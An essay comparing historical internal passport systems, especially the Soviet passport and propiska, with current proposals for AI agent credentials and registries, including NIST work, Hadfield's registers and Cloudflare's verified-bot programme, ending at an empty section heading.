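# Internal passports as a model for AI agent credentials, and the people such systems exclude

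## Internal passports, AI agents and the parts of an identity regime

An internal passport is an identity document that people must hold, and show when asked, to move, work or use services inside their own country. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, websites or accounts, without a person approving each step. Since 2024, researchers and standards bodies have argued that agents need identities of their own. Several proposals would give an agent a credential, issued through a registry, to present when it logs in to an account, makes a payment or books a service. Anyone who designs such a system must settle questions that states settled for people long ago, sometimes brutally: who may have a document, how to stop others from using it, where to require it, and what happens to those without one.

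An internal passport is for use within a country, and a resident who lacks one may be unable to leave a district, take a job or rent a room. Travellers show an ordinary passport to another state's officials at the border, so people who never go abroad can live without one. Early passports served both purposes, and even later the two kinds were not strictly separated. In France in 1815, an internal passport cost 2 francs and a foreign one 10, so many emigrants bought the internal one to get to Le Havre, where most ships to the United States departed.

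An identity card becomes an internal passport, in the sense used here, when rules make movement, work or services depend on showing it. The document's form matters little. Russia still issues a booklet called an internal passport, but it now serves mostly as an identity card. China uses identity cards to enforce *hukou*, a household registration system under which people need government permission to change their official place of residence. Hukou lost most of its force as a barrier to migration after the market reforms of the 1980s, but local authorities often refuse schooling and medical care to people who have moved without permission.

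The French system also shows the roles that recur in every identity system. A decree of October 1795 required anyone travelling beyond their canton, a small district, to carry a passport. The local mayor granted it, and officials elsewhere inspected it. In modern terms, the mayor is the issuer, the traveller the holder and the inspecting official the verifier. The passport is a credential, a document or signed data record that its holder uses to prove a claim, such as who they are or what they may do. The registry is the record that links the credential to a person.

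### What states wanted from internal passports

Internal passports have existed under very different governments. France kept them until 1862 and Sweden until 1860. The Russian and Ottoman empires had them, and the Soviet Union reintroduced them in 1932, partly to clear its large cities of people it considered undesirable. Many systems covered only part of the population. The slave states of the US required Black Americans to carry passes, and South Africa's pass laws under apartheid applied mainly to its Black majority. From 1885, Canada confined First Nations people to their reserves unless a government agent gave them a pass, although no law authorised this.

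Governments had overlapping motives for using internal passports. A record of where people live helps a government collect taxes and call up recruits. Requiring people to get permission to leave keeps labour in place and can also slow migration into cities. Police can use the document to sort people on sight. In France, for example, convicts who had served a sentence of forced labour received a yellow passport that made them outcasts.

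In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott grouped these motives under the term "legibility". Scott set out to explain why states so persistently try to settle nomads and other mobile peoples, and came to think they were arranging the population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent it from rebelling. Scott called the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew little about what its subjects owned, where they lived or even who they were. Permanent surnames are one of Scott's examples. Officials imposed them in most places because tax rolls, conscription lists and censuses are useless if nobody can tell which of several men named John an entry refers to. People often resisted, reasonably suspecting that a new list meant a new tax. On this account, the passport comes late in the process because it depends on a registry, which exists to serve whoever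 compiles it, even if the passport is also useful to its holder.

Scott explains why states want to know who people are, and the sociologist John Torpey explains how they came to decide who may move. Dauvergne (2001), in *Book Review*, summarises the central argument of Torpey's *The Invention of the Passport* (1999) as being that modern states have monopolised the legitimate "means of movement", mostly but by no means only across international borders. The phrase deliberately echoes Marx on the means of production and Max Weber on the state's monopoly of legitimate violence. People can still travel on their own, but only a state can make the journey lawful. In an earlier article, *Coming and Going*, Torpey prefers to say that states "embrace" their citizens rather than "penetrate" society, the more common description. To do that, states need to establish unambiguously who belongs and who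 does not. The article treats foreign passports, internal passes and identity cards as tools for this purpose, so the same document is designed to admit some people and exclude others.

Torpey's argument fits the web only in part. No state has a monopoly over which software may visit a website, and site owners can decide for themselves, but a few companies set the defaults for many of them. More than 20% of the web sits behind the network of Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for websites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. In 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI training crawlers by default on websites newly added to its network, though owners could choose otherwise. This is far from a state monopoly, but one firm's default setting can block crawlers from many websites at once.

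### How agents get in today

An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal, such as booking a cheap flight, and writes an instruction for a tool such as a search engine or a web browser. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The person or organisation the agent acts for is called the principal. The agent may be able to look up flights without a credential, but buying one normally requires an account that the agent can access.

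The simplest way for a principal to let an agent act for them is to hand over a password. Another is an API key, a long string of characters that a service gives to a customer and that the customer's software attaches to every request. A verifier cannot tell from either one who is acting. Suppose a woman gives her password to a shopping agent and a wrong order goes through. The shop's log shows that she placed it, and would look the same whether she made the mistake herself, the agent misread her wishes, a malicious web page hijacked the agent, or a thief found the password in one of the agent's files.

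*Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes widely used security standards, makes this complaint at length. It describes sharing passwords with agents as a common pattern that destroys accountability, and adds that API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity". A bearer token is a digital pass that works for whoever presents it. People often leave such keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an API key tends to give access to far more than the task requires. NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

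This work is at an early stage. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking organisations what they use agents for and which risks worry them, to help it choose a demonstration project. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project concerns agents inside companies, where an employer controls the agent and many of the systems it uses. Consumers' agents are a harder case, as NIST concedes, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

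A name alone doesn't help either, since any program can copy it. Web software normally identifies itself with a line of text called a user-agent string. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) compared the names AI crawlers gave with their network addresses and behaviour. It found that a significant portion of the requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else. Many sites let in crawlers with recognised names, and the impostors were exploiting this.

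### How much of the web's traffic is automated

Automated software now produces more than half of web traffic, by several estimates. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts the share at 53% for 2025, up from 51% in 2024. In July 2026, Weiss and colleagues cited a Cloudflare figure of more than 50% and described it as a threshold that "agent traffic" had crossed.

That label is misleading because automated traffic also includes search-engine indexing, price scraping, attacks and other activity that is decades old. The headline measure on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, a public tracker, is the share of requests for HTML pages that come from bots, not the share of visitors or of data. IBM's *The web’s top user?* reports that the tracker showed 57.6% for bots and 42.4% for humans in mid-2026. An IBM engineer quoted there points out that a person who asks a research agent one question may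 set off some 20 searches.

Agents in the strict sense are a much smaller group. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection and counts only its own customers' traffic, divides AI-driven traffic into crawlers that gather training data, scrapers that fetch fresh information for chatbots, and agents that navigate pages and fill in forms. In December 2025, crawlers made up 74% of AI-driven traffic, scrapers 24% and agents 1.7%. AI-driven traffic is only one part of automated traffic. Agent traffic had grown nearly 80-fold over the year, from a very low base, so its share is probably higher today.

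Some 77% of the agents' activity in 2025 was on product and search pages, where a shop rarely cares who is looking. Account pages took 8.8%, login steps 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. So about a sixth of agent activity already took place where a site would normally want to know whom it is dealing with, and where a credential would matter most.

### Signatures, and the first proposal for AI IDs

Most designs for agent credentials rely on digital signatures. The signer's software generates two matching numbers, a secret key and a public key. The signer keeps the first and publishes the second. To sign a record m, the software combines it with the secret key and produces a short string s, the signature. Anyone can then run a check on m and s with the public key, and the check succeeds only if someone with the secret key signed exactly that record:

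s = Sign(secret key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = true or false

If anyone changes a single character of m, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one, and checking a thousand signatures does not help a verifier make one. The signer never sends the secret key to the service, whereas a password is sent every time it is used, and anyone who intercepts it can reuse it. The check does not establish that the public key belongs to the issuer named on the record, that the issuer told the truth, or that the program presenting the record is the one the record describes.

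The idea of a general identity document for AI systems goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper attaches each ID to an "instance", roughly one user's chat session with one system, because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if the users gave different instructions or an attacker took over one of them. User accounts are too coarse for this because they do not distinguish between one user's sessions. API tokens are specific to a user or device and do not identify the same system across services.

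An ID in this scheme consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information about the instance, such as the company running it, test results, earlier incidents, and other instances it has started. Different parties could see different attributes. A service might learn which company runs the instance, while only a government authority could see the user's name.

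Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on such an ID, and all four also apply to paper passports. The ID must arrive unaltered, just as a passport must not have had a date changed. It must come from its supposed author and not a forger. It must belong to the instance that presents it, just as a passport must belong to the traveller who carries it. Finally, the recipient must trust the author, which no feature of the document can guarantee. Encrypted connections deal with alteration, and digital signatures deal with forgery. To check that an ID belongs to the instance presenting it, they propose using existing standards that attach a record of origin to a piece of content.

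They cautiously recommended limited experiments, above all where AI systems make payments or contact people, and wrote that instances without IDs "should still be allowed to access services". A payment service might, however, restrict how many requests it accepts from a system without one. An ID of that kind is not yet an internal passport, because agents without it can still use the service, only more slowly. But the difference may be small, since a service that slows unidentified agents enough excludes them in practice, even if its rules allow them in.

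This first proposal mostly compares agents with things. An aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history, a website's security certificate confirms its address, and a serial number allows a manufacturer to recall a faulty product. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, also compare agents with people and firms. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents might likewise need it only for consequential acts. They cite the passport as a warning about privacy, since it links to information about where its holder went and what they did. They cite the corporation as a model for going further than a registry. A company accepts legal and financial obligations and in exchange may own property and make contracts, and a bill before the Argentine Congress would create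 a comparable legal person operated by AI. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that accountability requires such an entity, and note that owners might use it to escape liability.

The choice of comparison affects who seems to be harmed by a refusal. An aircraft grounded for lack of a tail number does not seem to be a victim. A firm that registers gains powers it did not have before. An internal passport mostly restores the freedom to do what people did without papers before the rule existed, and anyone refused one loses that freedom. None of these proposals treats an agent as having such a freedom of its own to lose, but its principal does. When a clinic's booking system turns an agent away, the person who sent it goes without an appointment, even if that person's own papers are in order.

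### The four parts

An identity regime, whether for people or for software, has four parts: issue, binding, checking, and tracing with withdrawal.

Issuance is the decision to grant a credential. The issuer sets the conditions, examines the evidence and makes an entry in the registry. A French mayor, for example, asked for a certificate of good behaviour before granting one. The issuer of an agent's credential might be the AI company, the principal's employer or an independent registry. It would have to decide whether it was vouching for the agent, the principal or both.

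Binding is whatever ties a credential to its rightful holder, such as a photograph, a fingerprint or a secret key. Without it, the credential is a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Binding is where people and agents differ most obviously, because a person cannot lend out their face, but an operator can copy a program together with its key.

When a verifier demands a credential, it checks both who is asking (authentication) and whether they may do what they ask (authorisation). These checks are easy to confuse. A worker with a genuine passport may still be in a city where it does not allow him to live, and an agent with a valid credential may still be trying to spend more than its principal permitted. A principal's permission for an agent to act within stated limits is called a delegation, and a verifier needs to see it as well as the agent's name to authorise the agent properly.

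Tracing and withdrawal happen after a credential is issued, sometimes years later. An investigator starts with a credential used in an incident and works back through the registry to a responsible person. An issuer that learns of theft or misconduct can revoke the credential (cancel it before it expires), but this works only if verifiers find out.

Each part can shut out someone who is entitled to pass. An office may insist on a birth certificate that the applicant never had. A scanner may fail to read a worn fingerprint. An official at a checkpoint may misread the rules, or a clerk may cancel the wrong record. Such a refusal is an exclusion error. The remedy depends on which part caused it, because a better fingerprint scanner doesn't help someone the issuer turned away.

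## Issuing the document: who qualifies and who decides

The Soviet Union did much of its sorting of citizens at the passport office, before any policeman asked to see a document. The Bolsheviks had abolished the tsarist internal passports after the 1917 revolution, and a law of January 1922 let citizens of the Russian republic travel freely inside it, according to a review of anthropologist Albert Baiburin's *The Soviet Passport* in H-Soz-Kult, a German history forum. As late as 1930, a Soviet encyclopedia described passports as a tool of the police state and stated that Soviet law had no such system. The government brought them back by a decree of 27 December 1932.

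### Who got a Soviet passport

*Causes and Specifics of the Migration Crisis in Cities* (Ablazhey, 2026) traces the decree to a commission that began work in October 1932 under V. A. Balytsky, a deputy head of the OGPU, the political police. Its job was to design a passport system and "unload" Moscow, Leningrad and other big cities of their "surplus population". The state was forcing peasants into collective farms, and many left for the cities, where new factories needed workers. The urban population rose from 31.8 million in 1931 to almost 38.4 million in 1933, and the government struggled to feed and house the newcomers. Cities already registered their residents' addresses, but the commission concluded that registration did not work without passports.

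Under the published rules, people aged 16 or over needed a passport if they lived in a town or workers' settlement, or in the countryside close to Moscow, Leningrad, a few other cities or the western border. Officials started with the places most important to the government. The decree named eight cities, and by the spring of 1933 about 30 were "regime" cities, which had the tightest restrictions on residence. By the late 1940s there were 340. Some cities had requested the status. In November 1937 the authorities in Novosibirsk asked for it in order to stop the influx of people and "cleanse" the city of class enemies, and the government agreed.

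The rules on whom to refuse a passport were in a supplement of 14 January 1933 marked highly confidential, according to *Kilometres 51 and 101* by Vronska, Stiazhkina and Jones. Officials were to turn away former prisoners and exiles, even those convicted of minor crimes. They were also to refuse priests, private traders, most people who had fled to the USSR from abroad, and kulaks (peasants whom the state classed as rich) who had left the countryside, even if they now had factory jobs. Anyone without "socially useful" work was on the list too, apart from pensioners and invalids. So were people who had come to the city since the start of 1931 without an employer's invitation, if they had no fixed occupation or changed jobs too often.

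Historians disagree about the purpose of these measures. The older explanation is that Stalin's government wanted to keep starving peasants out of the cities during the famine of 1932–33. Gijs Kessler (2023), in *A.K. Baiburin The Soviet Passport*, another review of Baiburin's book, finds that archives opened in the 1990s cast considerable doubt on this explanation. The records point to a drive to purge the cities of people the government thought unreliable, which is also Baiburin's view. Ablazhey reports that most specialists still begin their explanations with the ruin of the villages and the strain on food supplies. Parts of the secret list fit each account. Hunger doesn't explain why it included priests and former prisoners, but the clause about arrivals since 1931 looks like a measure against recent migrants from the countryside.

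People who failed to get a passport had to leave their city. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), in *800 Workers in Moscow Refused Passports Must Leave City Within 10 Days*, reported that inspectors had refused 800 workers at one Moscow electrical plant, 200 of them for their class origins and the rest as alleged former kulaks, White Russians or criminals. They could not move to another large city, where the passport system also applied, or settle within 100 kilometres of Moscow or Leningrad or within 50 kilometres of Kharkiv.

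By August 1934 officials had issued 27 million passports in the Russian republic alone and had refused between 3% and 11% of applicants, according to Gregory's *Marginals and Former People*. The refusal rate understates how many people the system excluded, because applying gave the police a reason to look into a person's past, and Gregory thinks most people with something to hide never applied. In the restricted cities of the Kuzbass, a Siberian coalfield, officials expelled 4,189 people in 1933, while more than 27,000 others left.

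Gregory writes that some 400,000 people fled the country's cities in the first half of 1933. The historian David Shearer, whom Vronska and colleagues cite, gives the same number for the fall in the urban population over those months, the only real fall since the civil war. But people were still being born in the cities and moving to them, so a net fall of 400,000 implies that more than 400,000 left or died. In Ukraine, the famine accounts for part of the fall. Local figures are even harder to interpret. In Magnitogorsk, a new steel town, the records listed 250,000 residents before the passport campaign and about 75,000 during it. Ablazhey takes this as a sign of a steep decline but also reports that city authorities had a poor idea of how many people they governed, so some of the missing residents may have existed only on paper.

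Refusals also freed up housing. A family that had to leave Moscow or Kharkiv left its rooms behind, and neighbours denounced people whose homes they wanted. Police officials benefited too. In November 1934 Balytsky, by then head of Ukraine's interior ministry, told subordinates to secure for the ministry 15% of the housing that "undesirable elements" had vacated.

People could complain. Khaeichel Rodionoskii, a disabled civil war veteran in Kharkiv with three young children, wrote to the prosecutor's office that without a passport he "would be doomed to death by starvation". But he could only plead his circumstances, not argue that he didn't belong on the list, because he wasn't allowed to see it. Baiburin found that people came to treat the unpublished rules, which they could only guess from results, as the ones that counted. Some deliberately lost a passport with an incriminating entry,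 hoping to get a clean one, or married a stranger to gain an address in a restricted city.

### The residence stamp and the circular requirement

Passport holders also needed a *propiska* to live in a particular place. This was an address registration that the police stamped into the passport. According to H-Soz-Kult, a person without one could not get a job or live within 50 kilometres or more of cities, international borders and other sensitive places.

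The rules were circular. Baiburin calls an applicant's relationship to work "the main criterion for receiving a passport", but people needed a passport and a propiska to get work. Suppose a young man came to Kharkiv from a village to look for a job. The factory would ask for his propiska, the police would need a passport to stamp, and the passport office would ask where he worked. A long-standing resident with a job, a passport and a propiska had no trouble, since each helped to secure the others, but the newcomer had none of them. His best hope was an invitation from an employer, because the clause on recent arrivals applied only to people who had come without one.

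A circular requirement arises when an issuer accepts only evidence that is hard to get without the document itself. This can happen without any official intending it, because each office may have a sensible reason for its own demand, and the circle appears only when someone has to satisfy all of them at once. To break it, an office has to accept a different kind of evidence or let another person vouch for the applicant. More staff or faster processing won't help, because the applicant will still lack the required evidence.

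### Why collective farmers had no passport

The Soviet decree of 1932 left out most of the rural population, which had made up some 82% of the country in 1926. These people were the largest group without passports, and they had never been refused one. Officials gave passports to workers on state farms and to villagers inside the special zones, but generally not to members of collective farms. Kessler describes three kinds of territory: strategic areas with strict limits on who could settle, other towns where a passport was enough, and a countryside where people did not automatically receive one. Since nobody could legally move to a town without a passport, the rural population lacked a freedom that the Soviet constitution guaranteed.

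The government wanted peasants to stay on the farms and produce grain, but it also wanted workers for its new factories. Withholding passports by default served both aims, because officials could still issue them when industry needed labour. Ablazhey writes that the campaign aimed, among other things, to limit migration from the villages while letting surplus workers move to priority industrial areas. Farm chairmen and village councils decided who could leave. Under a 1953 statute, villagers could be away for at most 30 days, and only with a permit from the village council.

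The system reduced migration only briefly. Ablazhey finds that the number of people moving to the cities fell sharply in 1933 and 1934 but was back to its earlier level by 1935. The government also had to adjust the list of restricted areas several times because the limits on settlement were holding back the economy. The police still kept the power to decide which arrivals were legal.

A new statute entitled collective farmers to passports in 1974, more than 40 years after the decree, and officials finished issuing them only in 1981. Reviewers of Baiburin's book disagree about how much this changed. Kessler writes that villagers were then free to move to towns unless they belonged to a barred group. According to the H-Soz-Kult review, they still needed their supervisors' permission to leave the farm.

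### A public register for agents

No authority has yet settled which AI agents qualify for a credential. Hadfield (2026), *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contains the proposal closest to a state passport office, and it starts from the difficulty of suing an agent's owner. Suppose an agent orders goods from a supplier and no one pays the bill. To sue, the supplier needs a defendant over whom the court has authority and an address to which it can send the papers. If a company had placed the order, the supplier could look both up without tracking down the shareholders, because companies have to register and name someone who accepts legal documents on their behalf. An agent has no such entry, and the supplier may never find out who sent it.

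In mid-2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator could not complete a purchase until the user had typed in a name and card details. Identifying agents matters more as they work for days without supervision, so Hadfield wants governments to set up public registers and require agents to be on them, with identification that is "public, durable, and traceable".

The requirements for applicants would depend on who is liable for the agent, which Hadfield leaves to legislatures. One option is strict liability, under which the user or the developer pays for harm whether or not they were at fault. The register would then have to link every agent to an accountable person or business, and the applicant would need a legal identity and an address. Another option is to make agents legal persons that can own property, sue and be sued. The register would then list the agent's own assets and obligations, and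 the agent would need money or insurance to pay claims against it.

The state would decide on applications, but Hadfield does not set out grounds for refusal or a way to appeal. Under a parallel proposal for registering the most advanced AI models, developers would only have to disclose information, not meet any standard. A register of agents could work the same way. However, Hadfield expects legislatures to eventually set rules on how agents must be trained, and sees registration as an off-switch for agents that break them. Appeals might work as they do for companies. In many countries, the registrar must accept a company's application if it is complete and lawful, and the applicant can challenge a refusal in court.

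Hadfield argues that the register should be public because a private scheme can bind only its members and the people who deal with them. If an agent damages the systems of a firm that never joined the scheme, that firm cannot rely on the scheme's rules. This is a good reason to have a public record of who answers for an agent, but it does not show that every agent, even one that only looks up train times, should be on it.

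### A pseudonym from a private registry

A scheme from a workshop in August 2026 would put private registries in charge and would need no new law. The 25 participants came from universities, AI labs, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Hadfield and colleagues write that an agent would register with a third party, which would tie it to a principal and give it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". A pseudonymous identifier does not reveal its holder, but the registry can trace it to them, as a licensing office can trace a number plate. In existing standards for website logins, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so two shops cannot combine their records by matching identifiers.

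The registry would also hold an "agent profile" listing the AI models behind the agent, the tests they had been through and the company that provides the agent. The profile would name the principal, state what the agent may do and who approved it, and might include other details, such as the agent's purpose. A shop could ignore all this, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral party could hold sensitive data and release it only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm.

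To register, an agent would need a principal who is a legal person and agrees to be on file. The scheme deliberately excludes agents without a principal. A full profile would require more information, such as test results, which someone who builds an agent at home from a free model may not have.

The registry could turn an applicant away, and so could any business that wanted to see more than the applicant had. Hadfield and colleagues describe no way to appeal either decision. Because checks are optional, an agent without an identifier could still do a good deal. But Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for consequential actions, such as renting AI chips, and a registry's refusal could prevent an agent from taking those actions at all. The objection to private schemes in Hadfield's own paper also applies here. A stranger harmed by an agent could ask the registry to name the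 principal, but without new legislation, the registry's duty to answer would depend on its contracts and on what existing courts could order.

Registries would also have to decide what counts as one applicant. Agents can be copied, split into different versions or merged, and Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. A registry could not examine every short-lived copy the way a passport officer can interview each citizen, so it would probably approve a principal or a platform once and then issue identifiers to its agents automatically. Most of the scrutiny would then fall on the people and companies behind the agents.

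### Cloudflare's directory and open lists

Cloudflare already accepts and rejects agents. In August 2025 it began to recognise "signed agents" (Lee, *The age of agents*), which took their directions from individual users, ran on a platform that signed their requests, and followed Cloudflare's policy. The first were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which Cloudflare described as partners. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the category into its older programme for "Verified" bots.

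A bot or agent must now meet two conditions set out in Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. It must identify itself honestly, with a cryptographic signature or through its network address. It must also behave well, which means obeying site owners' crawling instructions, keeping its request rate reasonable and not attacking sites. In practice, the operator needs a Cloudflare account and a way for Cloudflare to contact it. An operator that uses signatures must also publish its public keys at a web address, according to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*.

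When people send agents through a shared platform, Cloudflare calls the platform an "intermediary" and approves it rather than its users. The users do not apply themselves, so their access depends on the platform's reputation, and they have no standing to object if Cloudflare rejects the platform. Cloudflare is testing a way to pass on information about the end user, so that a website can apply its own preferences to whoever is ultimately responsible for a request.

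Until recently, operators had little idea what happened after they submitted a bot to Cloudflare. They told the company that the process felt like a "black box", according to Laxman in *BotBase for Operators*. A member of staff judged each application against an internal rubric, and applicants had to email support to learn its status. Cloudflare later added a status page, but it did not at first give the reason for a rejection, as an earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* shows.

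In August 2026 Cloudflare automated most of the review because new submissions per year had grown about sevenfold since 2023, too many to check by hand. Software now looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name does not overlap with another's, tests whether the bot's method of identification works, and refers doubtful cases to staff. Cloudflare also began telling rejected applicants why it had turned them down and what to change before resubmitting. This is a real improvement, and more than Rodionoskii got. But the same company reviews the resubmission, and Laxman mentions no outside body that could overrule it.

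An older version of the rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, also required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains before the company would list it, because a bot with less traffic might not show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. A new bot would have struggled to reach that number if websites blocked it for being unlisted. The current rules mention no minimum and require only that Cloudflare has not seen the bot misbehave, which a newcomer with no record can satisfy.

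*Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explains that until July 2026 websites let verified bots in by default. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, but a verified bot now gets in only if the site allows its category, such as search or agents. From September 2026, websites new to Cloudflare blocked agents by default on pages with advertisements. This resembles the Soviet system, in which a passport made a citizen eligible in general but living in a particular place required a separate stamp. The Soviet police issued both, whereas Cloudflare verifies agents and each site owner can decide whether to admit them.

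In *Beyond IP lists* (2025), Cloudflare also proposes a way for others to keep lists of agents they trust. Each list is a plain text file of web addresses, and each address leads to the public keys of one agent or operator. The operator can write a separate "card" with a name, contact details and the agent's purpose, but nobody else has to confirm its contents. Anyone can publish a list, and a website can use several at once. For example, a university might keep a list of research agents, and a shop might import both that list and Cloudflare's own.

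To appear on a list, an operator needs published keys and a curator willing to include it. It doesn't necessarily have to fill out an application form, and if one curator says no, it can try another or start its own list. Getting websites to use that list is harder. An operator that appears only on its own list gains very little, and small sites may well choose whichever list their security provider offers.

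### Identifiers for organisations

An agent's credential could build on an identifier that companies already have, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). This 20-character code identifies organisations that take part in financial transactions. The G20 governments backed it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which banks owed money to whom. The non-profit Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and accredits the organisations that issue the codes. These issuers check each applicant's details, usually against an official company register.

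The verifiable LEI is a digitally signed version of the LEI. GLEIF approves issuers, which sign credentials for organisations. An organisation can then arrange credentials for people in particular roles, such as its finance director. A company could extend the chain to an agent that places orders on its behalf. The supplier's software would follow the signatures back from the agent to the company and from the company to GLEIF. This check would identify the organisation behind the agent, but it would not show whether the agent does its job well.

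An applicant for a verifiable LEI must already have an ordinary LEI and renew it every year for a fee. Its representatives must also prove their own identity. An issuer can refuse an applicant that doesn't meet these requirements. The applicant can try another issuer, but all issuers work under GLEIF's rules, so another is likely to refuse for the same reason. Errors in an LEI record can be challenged, but if the error comes from the company register, the company must first get it corrected there. Private individuals cannot normally get an LEI unless they are in business, so this route doesn't help someone who wants an agent to book a dentist appointment.

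The name "agent passport" also appears in some Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These are individual drafts that no working group has adopted. They are not standards, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it. Even if one became a standard, a common format for agent passports would not determine who issued them or who qualified.

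### One state and many issuers

Agent credentials differ most obviously from the Soviet passport in having several issuers. A worker whom the Moscow police turned away could not apply to a competing passport office, and the refusal applied in every other restricted city. An agent's operator can apply to several registries and lists, though how much that helps depends on which ones websites accept. Because so many websites use Cloudflare, rejection by Cloudflare harms an operator far more than rejection by a small list, but still less than refusal harmed a Soviet worker.

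A choice of issuers also has a drawback, because a private registry has no general duty to accept anyone, and someone it rejects may have no right to a hearing. Hadfield's public register would be easier to hold to account, because a legislature could write the grounds for refusal into law and let courts review the decisions. But if the law required agents to be on it, a rejected applicant would have no other issuer to try. The Soviet applicant had neither a second issuer nor a fair appeal. None of the four routes yet offers both, but a scheme for agents could if several private issuers worked under a law that required them to give reasons for a refusal and allowed an outside body to overturn it.

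The other difference is that agents apply for a status, while Soviet citizens were largely stuck with theirs. The rules put a child born on a collective farm at a disadvantage from birth. The passport recorded its holder's ethnicity, which from 1940 depended on the parents' ethnicity, and officials could refuse a man a passport because his family had once owned too much land. Shearer argues that the passport system turned the police label "socially harmful element" into a social status that the law punished. Agents have no family history, and if Cloudflare rejects one because its signature does not work, the operator can fix the signature. If the agent has a bad reputation, the operator may be able to retire it and register another.

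The comparison holds rather better for the principal. Hadfield's register would require an accountable person or business under strict liability, the workshop's registry would require a legal person, and the verifiable LEI requires an organisation whose representatives can prove who they are. Each depends on papers that a state has already issued. Someone who cannot get an identity document may be unable to register a company or meet a registry's requirements, and will then have no credential for their agent, however well the agent behaves.

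## Tying the document to its bearer

Screening passport applicants carefully achieves little if holders can lend their passports to other people. The first passports issued under the Soviet decree of 1932 had no photograph, so an official who doubted a bearer's identity could rely only on the written details and the bearer's answers. From October 1937 the police pasted in a photograph and kept a second copy on file.

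### Description, photograph and fingerprint

A written description is easy to get past. In 1838 Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland with a borrowed sailor's paper. It described a man with much darker skin, but the train conductor only glanced at it. For an earlier escape attempt, Douglass had forged passes in a slaveholder's name. A digital signature would have exposed those passes, because the slaveholder never signed them, but not the sailor's paper, which was genuine and belonged to someone else.

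A photograph makes it harder to borrow someone else's document. An official can use it to check one face against one document, but not to find out whether the holder has a second document under another name. That requires searching a register, and a search by name fails if people change their names. The Bengal police had this problem in the 1890s, when people on their registers often stopped using the names recorded there. Edward Henry, who ran the force, tried body measurements and then fingerprints. His system sorted people by which of their ten fingers had a whorl pattern. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, so a clerk could search one group instead of the whole collection.

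South Africa tried to build a register like this for most of its population. In the 1950s and 1960s, the apartheid government issued all Africans a "reference book" that the pass laws required them to carry. Africans called it the *dompas*, the stupid pass. A central bureau in Pretoria, which officials called the *Bewysburo*, or bureau of proof, was to hold everyone's fingerprints and record every change in their tax status and their right to live in a town. Staff had to classify millions of people's prints by hand while also entering a stream of changes, and they could not keep up. The plan failed, but the police continued to demand the books.

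In *Documentary government and mathematical identification*, the historian Keith Breckenridge (2021) separates government by document from government by biometrics (body measurements such as fingerprints) and stresses that they affect what ordinary people can do in different ways. Biometric systems linked to credit records are now replacing faulty paper registers in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Computers have removed the need to sort prints by hand, but biometric systems can still fail to recognize an honest holder, as Indian welfare claimants with worn fingerprints have found.

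### Four things a credential might identify

An agent has no face or fingerprint to compare with its papers. Its behaviour is no substitute, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of an agent's identity: its model, its configuration, its running process and its delegated authority. A credential for one of these proves little about the others.

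The model is the trained network, stored as a file of billions of numbers. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, a short string that changes if any of those numbers changes. A signed hash can show that a file is the one the developer released. By itself, it does not show that a remote server is running that file, and it cannot distinguish between deployments of the same model, which all have the same hash. Many developers publish a "model card" describing a model's training and test results, but nothing in the card ties it to the model that is running.

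The configuration turns a general model into, say, a purchasing agent. It consists of standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the tools and accounts the agent may use. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent has an "agent card" that lists its skills and how to reach it. A signature on the card shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. But operators write their own cards and no outsider checks them, so a dishonest operator can list skills its agent doesn't have.

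A running process is one execution of the software on a particular machine. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software in data centres, gives each process a short-lived certificate. Before issuing one, a companion program called SPIRE checks details such as the account the process runs under and the hash of its software package. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get another program's certificate simply by requesting it. The certificate identifies the connected process but can't show what it will do next.

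A token for delegated authority can name both the user and the agent and limit what the agent may do. Existing standards handle this well when a user delegates directly to one agent. The difficulty starts when that agent passes part of the job to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets a service at the end of such a chain trace the permission back to the person who gave it. Each step should also narrow the permission, but services describe permissions in different terms, so software can't reliably tell when a step has widened one.

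Many organisations don't yet use credentials of this kind. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

### A thousand copies of one agent

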